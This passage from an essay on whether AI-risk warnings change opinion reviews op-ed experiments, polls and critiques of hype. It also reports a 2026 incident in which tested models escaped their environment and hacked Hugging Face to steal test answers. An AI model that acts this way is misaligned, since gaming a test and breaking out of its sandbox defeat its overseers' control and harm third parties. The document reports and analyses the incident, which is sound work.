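The mass sample was 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small jobs, who earned a dollar per survey. Each read one op-ed or none, then answered questions on all five subjects. The op-eds kept their original masthead, typeface and byline, and readers spent two to four minutes on them. Participants answered the questions again 10 and 30 days later, without seeing the op-ed again.

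The table shows how far each op-ed moved its readers towards the author's position on the main question about its subject, measured on a seven-point scale immediately after they read it.

| What the op-ed argued | Outlet | Mass sample | Elite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, not taxpayers, should fund Amtrak, the national passenger railway | Newsweek | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Politicians bully scientists who question alarm about the climate | Wall Street Journal | 0.43 | Not tested |
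| A flat income tax should replace the tax code | Wall Street Journal | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Vouchers for private insurance should replace government health care for veterans | New York Times | 0.77 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Wall Street does the public real good | USA Today | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Coppock and colleagues summarize this as a shift of about half a point. The average was 0.68 points in the mass sample and 0.42 in the elite sample. In the mass sample, Democrats moved by 0.58 points and Republicans by 0.88, so the op-eds did not appeal only to readers who already agreed. They had almost no effect on opinions about the other subjects, with only two of those 20 comparisons statistically significant. This suggests that people responded to the particular argument they had read.

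About half of the effect had faded by the tenth day, but hardly any more had faded by the thirtieth. The researchers tentatively suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to the front of a reader's mind, which wears off quickly, and also supplies information, which lasts. About 31 per cent of participants missed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that the op-eds had influenced who dropped out.

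For the elite sample, the researchers emailed 32,498 people, including journalists, congressional staff, law professors and bankers. The 2,181 who completed the survey, under 7 per cent, may have been unusually willing to consider an argument. They were harder to persuade than the mass sample, but three of the four op-eds clearly shifted their views on the main question.

*Errata*, a later note on the article, lists ten corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. The article's text slightly understated both sample sizes. It also gave the average effects as 0.30 and 0.50 standard deviations, when they were 0.28 for the elites and 0.52 for the mass sample. The article reported that the elites spent 25 to 45 seconds less on the op-eds, but the average difference was only 17.4 seconds, so hurried reading is a weaker explanation for their smaller shift.

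### The price of a changed mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change one reader's mind with an op-ed. They multiplied the number of readers by the share who change their minds, then divided the cost of the op-ed by the result.

The researchers gave two estimates of what an op-ed costs: $5,000 to $25,000 to have one ghostwritten and placed, or about $50,000, the price of an advertisement of the same size in the New York Times. To estimate readership, they multiplied each outlet's circulation by the share of its readers who look at the opinion pages, and assumed that one in four of those people reads any given op-ed. For the New York Times, that is 2,134,150 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 507,000 readers. The average for the four outlets is about 400,000.

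The researchers calculated the share who changed their minds from the experiment's results. They counted people as agreeing with the author if they scored above the median of the control group, which had read nothing. By that definition, half of the control group agreed, compared with about 70 per cent of op-ed readers, a difference of 20 percentage points.

In the best case, an op-ed costs $5,000, reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20% of them, or about 6 cents per person persuaded. In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000, reaches 200,000 people and persuades 10% of them, or $2.50 per person persuaded. The researchers consider 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range, which is their own judgement based on these two calculations.

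The cost range is probably too low. A reader who moves only from just below the median to just above it counts as a changed mind. And if half the effect disappears within ten days, a lasting change costs about twice as much.

The experiment also skipped the hardest step, getting someone to read the op-ed at all, because the researchers showed it to people who had agreed to take a survey. Newspaper readers can skip an op-ed if the headline bores or annoys them, and may find the opposing case on the same page. Coppock and colleagues therefore accept that the effects they measured may be an upper bound. They also cite a field experiment by Gerber and colleagues, who sent randomly chosen Virginia residents the Washington Post or the Washington Times. The newspapers made little difference to what people knew or thought about political events, although both raised support for the Democratic candidate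 for governor.

The researchers estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2 per cent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little for any poll to detect. The effect on elites may matter more. Agreement with the author rose by 12 points in the elite sample, and a scientist who persuaded a few dozen congressional aides could influence an AI bill without visibly changing public opinion.

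### Tests with warnings about AI

Several groups have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, shown them a warning, and then asked again. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, describes its test of articles and videos in *Paper Summary*. It repeated the test in April 2023 with newer items, including two op-eds from Time. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a similar test of short written arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience of a talk at Harvard.

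| Test | What people read, saw or heard | People | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, earlier test | An article or video | 500 | Rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Yudkowsky's op-ed in Time | 50 | Rose by 11 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Op-ed in Time by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 50 | Rose by about 4 points |
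| AI Impacts, main round | One short argument | 500 | Rose by about 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | A talk, a discussion and questions, lasting about an hour | 89 | Rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent |

The Observatory asked only about extinction, while the other two also asked about a severe and lasting loss of human power, so the starting figures are not comparable. Neither the Observatory nor Kestin and Soares had a control group. People who answer the same question twice within an hour or so, with a warning in between, can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted.

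The Observatory's test is the only one of these that used real op-eds about extreme AI risk. Its researchers concluded that reputable outlets persuade people more, but of the two op-eds in Time, one produced the largest average rise on their measure of probability and the other produced one of the two smallest. This fits the label experiments, in which the source of a text made little difference. Each op-ed had 50 readers, so chance could also explain much of the gap between the two.

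The most instructive results come from what AI Impacts called "a small and scrappy poll" of about 570 people, conducted in four rounds. In the main round, 65 per cent gave the same probability after reading an argument, 20 per cent gave a higher one and 15 per cent a lower one. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which suggested only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. So people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds.

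In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. The first round was very small and the rounds were not a randomised comparison, but the result gives reason to doubt that the effects of an op-ed carry over to news about an open letter, since reporters often quote critics. Journal opinion pieces may also be less persuasive than op-eds, because their authors are supposed to acknowledge other views.

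The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a bad sign for open letters. A reader of the AI Impacts post plausibly suggested that the experts' figure reassured many participants. The argument cited experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5 per cent, but participants had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11. The extinction statement avoids this problem because it contains no number.

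At the Harvard event, a willing audience heard a longer and more demanding argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Most (54) did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

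The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction, and 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement before the talk began. A further 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares, the speaker, was also a co-author of the paper. Still, newcomers shifted more than experts, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, because experts had heard them before.

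### Polls around the letters of 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans a few weeks after the pause letter and again just after the extinction statement. From its first poll, of 2,444 adults in April 2023, it estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. The polling company YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour, using three wordings of the question. Support hardly varied between them, although one mentioned more than 1,000 signatories and another included a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed, which it thinks may explain its lower figure.

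In the second poll, on 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 adults the extinction statement. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. But 68 per cent worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the harmful effects of AI, compared with 71 per cent in April (72 per cent in the April report). Rethink Priorities calculated that a random American from the June poll would be more worried than one from the April poll 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

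These polls can't isolate the effect of the extinction statement. Their participants were different, and the small difference between the results could be chance. The second poll began only three days after the statement came out, when many participants had probably not heard of it. There was also other prominent AI news in the seven weeks between the polls, such as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely about the dangers. The pause letter had already been in the news for weeks by the April poll, so it may already have affected that result.

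The 59 per cent figure also shows only that people agreed with the statement, not that it persuaded them. Many might have agreed a year earlier if asked. In the same poll, half of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 per cent or more, and someone who believes that has good reason to agree with the statement without having seen it before.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have reduced agreement with the statement. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36 per cent of those who disagreed said other problems were more important, the most common objection. Many of them specifically rejected the comparison with nuclear war, and some of those might have accepted a statement that only called for action on AI.

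### What people say would move them to act

Campaigners need people to act as well as agree. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a Seismic Foundation paper, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

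Extinction had the lowest average score of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs scored highest, and children also scored well. Extinction ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, but last or second to last in most other groups.

Because participants had to choose between messages, the results only rank the messages against each other. They do not show how many people would sign a petition about extinction, or whether reading about it makes anyone more worried. The message ranked last of six could still persuade some people. The results also rely on what participants said would move them to act, not on observed behavior.

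Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. The result supports the kind of campaign they recommend, which uses everyday concerns to build pressure for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously but think that talking about it directly is a poor way to win support.

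Trippenbach and colleagues also examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. This is some of the clearest evidence that a letter made ordinary people curious about the subject, though the peak was small and brief. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly then, apparently as a side effect of that coverage.

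The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement. They also leave out people who searched for other terms, such as "AI risk" or "AI safety", and people who read about the statement in a newspaper without searching for it. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on a chart, so a popular term can make a rarer one look almost flat. The data are better at showing when interest rose than how many people were interested.

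### American opinion in late 2026

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many wanted the same priority for protecting workers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys for the website Our World in Data and finds more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

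Comparing these figures with polls from 2023 is risky because the wording matters so much. In early 2023 a Monmouth University poll found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About three months later Rethink Priorities found 48 per cent in a poll that offered more answer choices and described AI differently.

The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this difficulty by asking the same open question in every survey. It asks roughly 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI.

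| Date | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The 3-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance with samples of this size, although the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit both fell within that year. The 10-point rise in 2026 is probably too large to be chance. The Observatory attributes it to faster progress in AI, the summer's incidents of AI systems escaping control, and the media attention those incidents received. It does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful in itself, because the method is rough and some participants did not take the questions seriously.

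Letters and op-eds are unlikely to explain most of a change that large. If each op-ed shifts opinion by 0.02 points, a 10-point rise would take 500 successful op-eds, even if each reached different readers and none of the effects faded. An incident like the Hugging Face breach can reach far more people through ordinary news, and the breach persuaded Engagious's listeners after company leaders' warnings had failed to.

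People also have much more direct experience of AI than they had in 2023. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans' views are mostly negative even though they use AI more than ever. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that hostility to both AI and the data centres that run it has grown as people have become more familiar with AI. The same pattern appears between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Wealthy countries differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that using AI makes people afraid of it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are negative about AI mainly because they have only read about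 it.

Much of this hostility has little to do with extreme risk. People who dislike a nearby data centre or fear for their jobs may tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast without ever having thought about extinction. Even the large majority who favour human control could include people who are thinking mainly of customer service.

Warnings and events may also change opinion together. Someone who read in 2023 that AI systems might escape human control had a ready explanation for the Hugging Face breach three years later. A poll can't distinguish that person from someone who first heard of the danger in a news report about the breach.

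## Charges of hype and self-interest, and the replies

On the day the extinction statement came out, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker charged that the claim goes beyond the evidence, that the warning serves those who make it, and that it distracts people from "the concrete harms of AI today". Each charge needs its own answer, because whether people stand to gain from a warning doesn't determine whether they are right.

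### What the texts claimed and what had happened by late 2026

Two days after the pause letter reached the news, four researchers whose work it cited rejected it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" about hypothetical risks. They objected especially to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

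Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, made a similar charge against essays and op-eds. They accept that AI can do harm, but object to what they call "fear appeals and threat inflation". Their warning signs include quasi-religious language, references to films like The Terminator, calls for military intervention, and silence about what the proposed measures would cost. These are features of how a text is written, so they can't show whether its claims are true. Comparing the claims with later events is a better test.

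| Text | Claim | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest AI systems | Supported by the Hugging Face breach |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI might take all the jobs, or outsmart and replace people (put as questions) | Had not happened, but the letter gave no date |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | The risk of extinction deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | A judgement that events can't settle |
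| The 2024 Science paper | AI may follow the letter of its task and not what developers intended | Fits the Hugging Face breach closely |
| The 2024 Science paper | AI "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" | Happened on a small scale after about two years |
| The 2024 Science paper | AI progress makes further AI progress faster | Probably right, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models wrote most of its new code |
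| The 2024 Science paper | AI might outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next | Open until the end of 2039 |
| The 2024 Science paper | Without enough caution, people may irreversibly lose control, with mass loss of life | Had not happened |

The breach is the best evidence so far for the warnings. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A model that steals the answers gets a high score without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, which is the kind of failure Bengio and colleagues had described. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had contained it.

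The same facts also partly support the critics. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, and in this case a company had tested its models' hacking skills in an environment the models could escape. People also regained control quickly, so the incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

The pause letter is hard to check against later events because it contains more questions than predictions. Coyne (2023), in *Using AI to cheat*, quotes its four main questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This counts against anyone who thought the next model would be deadly, but the letter made no such prediction. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, it called for "merely a stepping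 back" from a race.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whether the extinction statement was right. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through the three and a half years after the statement without one would then be 0.99 to the power of 3.5, or about 97 per cent. If there were no danger, it would be 100 per cent, so the absence of a catastrophe barely helps to decide between the two views. It helps even less because most of those who warn expect the danger to come from AI more capable than any built so far.

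Claims about such future AI can't be tested directly, but the 2024 Science paper also made several testable claims about the steps leading to it. That is a strong point in its favour, although "may soon" sets no deadline. Hedging like this makes authors less likely to be proved wrong, but it also earns them less credit when they are right.

The main reply to the charge that the warnings lack evidence is that a warning doesn't need proof. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that people who dismiss the danger ignore how risk management works. As the title suggests, the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

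The evidence needed to justify a precaution also depends on how much harm the precaution would do. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden, so a small risk could justify it. A worldwide halt to AI training would delay useful medicines along with dangerous models, so its supporters need a much stronger case. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, who worry about rules that could "chill or cancel beneficial innovation", are right to ask that regulators count such harms.

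### Yudkowsky's op-ed and the airstrike sentence

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' first example of extreme rhetoric is Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed of 29 March 2023. He argued that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build AI much smarter than people, everyone will most likely die. He said that developers don't know how to make an AI care about people, and that one that didn't care could use people's atoms for something else. Engineers usually learn from a failed first attempt, but he thought nobody would survive this one. He said that making such AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would not be nearly enough.

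The op-ed therefore called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling limit on computing power, and the tracking of all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. It said that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

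Many critics treated those lines as representing the whole article. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they refused to stop. The headline was roughly accurate, because the op-ed ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But VICE misread the op-ed as proposing a nuclear threat. Yudkowsky explained on 31 March that the strike would use conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk came from the other country's possible retaliation.

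On the same day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the op-ed at a White House briefing. He quoted an expert as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre replied that the White House had seen the institute's letter and that its own "comprehensive blueprint" had been in place since October.

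Yudkowsky's op-ed came up at the White House within two days, but the exchange included almost none of its argument. Doocy presented the whole sentence as a quotation, but only the second half is in the op-ed. Jean-Pierre answered as if the question were about a letter, perhaps confusing the op-ed with the pause letter. Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, although the op-ed says that the danger does not depend on consciousness.

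Yudkowsky's first defence, added to the article on 30 March, was that every law rests on force and that an honest writer should admit it. People who break a law can go to prison, and a treaty that nobody will enforce is worth little. He distinguished this lawful force from violence by individuals, and conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories. Striking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent.

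The dispute came back in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, the 20-year-old accused had written about "our impending extinction". This links him to fears about AI, but not to any particular op-ed or letter.

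Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that such attacks are wrong and useless. If one executive or company disappeared, others would carry on with the same chips, so only a law that applied everywhere could help. Yudkowsky also complained that opponents had invented a quotation about bombing data centres, and recalled having one day to write the op-ed because TIME wanted it to be topical. With more time, Yudkowsky might have involved a cautious colleague, but would probably have kept the sentence, since Yudkowsky says it was worded carefully and still defends it.

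Yudkowsky is right that calling for an enforced treaty is different from calling for arson. But the airstrike sentence was likely to get more attention than the reasoning around it, and an op-ed writer can't control which line other people quote. The article may still have persuaded people who read all of it, as the Existential Risk Observatory's small test suggests.

Some supporters of strict rules think talk of extinction puts officials off. On the web page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares present endorsements of their book that suggest otherwise. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved "serious consideration". Authors choose which endorsements to print, so the page can't show how many officials the subject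 put off.

### Who gains from a warning

Executives who sign warnings about their own products are the easiest to accuse of self-interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. Meredith Whittaker, who was pushed out of Google in 2019 and is now president of the Signal Foundation, said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that people would know the warnings weren't "just theater" when the signatories quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. She compared them to a US president asking for somebody to issue an executive order.

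One explanation for their signatures is that warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is, which may appeal to investors. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote in an essay quoted by PopSci that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", like someone who wants to look dangerous without having to fight. He added in an email to the magazine that most of them mean well.

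*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why investment and warnings grew together. ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed worried more people. This probably explains most of the growth, since customers and investors could try ChatGPT for themselves, but it does not rule out a smaller advertising effect from the warnings.

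Another explanation is that companies want rules that keep out rivals. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license AI companies that could prove they had the resources to develop AI safely. A large company can meet that condition more easily than a new one. Altman also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if the EU regulated AI too heavily. Fast Company suggested that Altman might prefer rules about distant dangers, which Congress could not pass soon, to rules about present ones.

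This suspicion is reasonable for Altman's proposal, but the extinction statement contains no rule that could exclude anyone. The 2024 Science paper by Bengio and colleagues does propose licences for exceptionally capable future systems. It calls for the strictest scrutiny of the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and little bureaucracy for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. It also proposes making developers legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Such rules would cost the largest companies most if legislators kept the exemptions.

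Spinellis made a more specific accusation against the pause letter in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointing out that a halt above the level of GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while other companies, including employers of some signatories, caught up. The most prominent signatory was Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had rejected the letter, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that its narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI".

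One reply is that many signatories had nothing of this kind to gain. Bengio, who runs a research institute in Montreal, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Hinton left Google to speak more freely and then signed the extinction statement. Even if rivalry with OpenAI explains Musk's signature, it doesn't explain theirs.

Gebru and colleagues reject even this reply. They describe academics enjoying an "AI summer" as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". The acknowledgements of the 2024 Science paper partly support this. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the article was written. Dawn Song was president of Oasis Labs, Trevor Darrell had co-founded Prompt AI, and Pieter Abbeel had co-founded Covariant. At least five of the 25 authors therefore had ties to technology companies, though this does not show that the whole group was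 beholden to them.

Nonprofits have interests too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has had donors including Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, according to Asher, and an organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe would have trouble raising money if people stopped believing in that catastrophe. Critics can also have interests. Thierer and Barkley both work for policy institutes, and their paper argues against strict rules. These interests don't settle who is right about AI, but readers can use them to decide whose factual claims to check first.

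### Company leaders and Pacing the Frontier

Pacing the Frontier is a better test of the self-interest charge than the extinction statement, because its signatories asked for something that could restrict their own companies. According to Nolan, the signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Dragan, who by then led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

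Whittaker's objection also applies to these leaders. Amodei runs a company and could slow its research without asking Washington. The experts Nolan cites reply that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, so the companies need neutral rules that bind everyone and a way to verify compliance. This answers much of Whittaker's comparison, because a president who signs an executive order need not worry that a competitor will refuse to sign one.

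AI companies are still responsible for keeping the promises they have already made. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have shown that a model had reached that level, but as of the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether one had. It did say that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Whether a company keeps such a promise is much better evidence of its sincerity than its chief scientist's signature on a statement.

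The theory that companies want to shut out rivals fits this statement rather badly. A slowdown that affected only the most advanced systems would give smaller companies time to catch up. But the leading companies might keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, and expensive verification could be hard on newcomers. Pacing the Frontier does not specify how a slowdown would work, so it is impossible to tell which effect would be larger.

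A more ordinary business motive is also possible. The US government had just restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had published few rules for doing so. Companies in that position might well prefer a predictable system, even a strict one. That preference would be self-interested, but it could also serve the public.

Many of the signatories had less to gain than their leaders did. Those who withheld their names could not win publicity by signing. Employees may own company shares, but a slowdown could easily reduce their value. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement across so many "bitter rivalries" was a warning to take seriously.

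### Attention to present harms

DAIR answered the extinction statement by republishing the response by Gebru and colleagues to the pause letter. They list harms that companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking data and artists' work without payment, producing a flood of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They want companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do, and the people most affected, such as migrants and gig workers, to have a say.

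Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. One of the letter's four questions is about machines flooding information channels with propaganda, and they welcome its proposal for marking synthetic media. The charge fits the extinction statement better, because its single sentence mentions no harm AI was already causing.

PopSci quotes Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, as saying it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote "This is not a question of either/or", and their proposals include work on both reducing bias and preventing loss of control. Nature's editors sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes the editorial as calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

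Experiments can test whether warnings make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

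Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
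| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction charge, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It also did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Based on a rough calculation from the June figures, the true effect lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction among those participants was probably slight. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

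These results are strong evidence against the idea that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because people can easily add a worry, but a parliamentary committee's time and a research funder's budget are fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators unresolved. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

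Some legislators evidently share that concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that focusing on existential risk suits rich countries and does little for people in poorer ones, whom AI may already be harming.

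News coverage gives little support to the stronger version of the charge, that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed", as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers the period Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain about, found existential risk in only a small share of articles on harm from AI. Existential risk may still have dominated front pages or private meetings in a particular week.

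### What journal editing and disclosure change

A journal article gives critics less to quote than an op-ed does. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian and co-author of the 2024 Science paper, wrote a New York Times op-ed with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in March 2023. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use it as an example of extreme rhetoric, with lines such as "We have summoned an alien intelligence" and a warning that "a curtain of illusions" could descend over humanity. The Science paper expresses much the same worry in language that is harder to mock but much less memorable, saying that AI could weaken "our shared understanding of reality".

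Texts with calmer wording are still drawn into the dispute. Hoes and Gilardi call the existential-risk narrative "largely speculative", and the first source they cite for that narrative is the 2024 Science paper. Both sides can also point to peer-reviewed work, since Gebru and colleagues mention that their own earlier paper on language models was peer reviewed.

Competing-interest statements are more useful against the charge of self-interest. Readers of the Science paper can see that Clune advised Google DeepMind and decide for themselves whether that matters. Signature letters usually list each signer's employer but not their shares or consulting fees, and an op-ed may have only a line about the writer at the end. Critics can also use a disclosure against a scientist, but they then have to explain how a particular tie could have affected a particular claim, which is fairer than a general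 accusation of bad faith.

Such statements leave out much of what critics object to. They cover an author's own jobs and investments, but Gebru and colleagues criticize a whole field's dependence on technology companies. Journals also don't ask authors to declare their philosophical beliefs, and Gebru and colleagues trace the pause letter to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, which they consider a dangerous ideology.

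A letter's organisers could copy the useful part of this practice by asking every signatory to disclose, in one line, any salary, shares or grants from AI companies. On the pause letter, those lines would have quickly shown readers how Musk's financial interests differed from Bengio's, while on Pacing the Frontier more than a thousand of them would have been nearly identical.

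## What governments and companies did after the warnings

A warning has probably influenced a decision if an official quotes it, if a government or company does the specific thing it asked for, or if people involved in the decision say it mattered. Timing alone isn't enough, because scientists now publish warnings so often that almost any AI policy will come soon after one.

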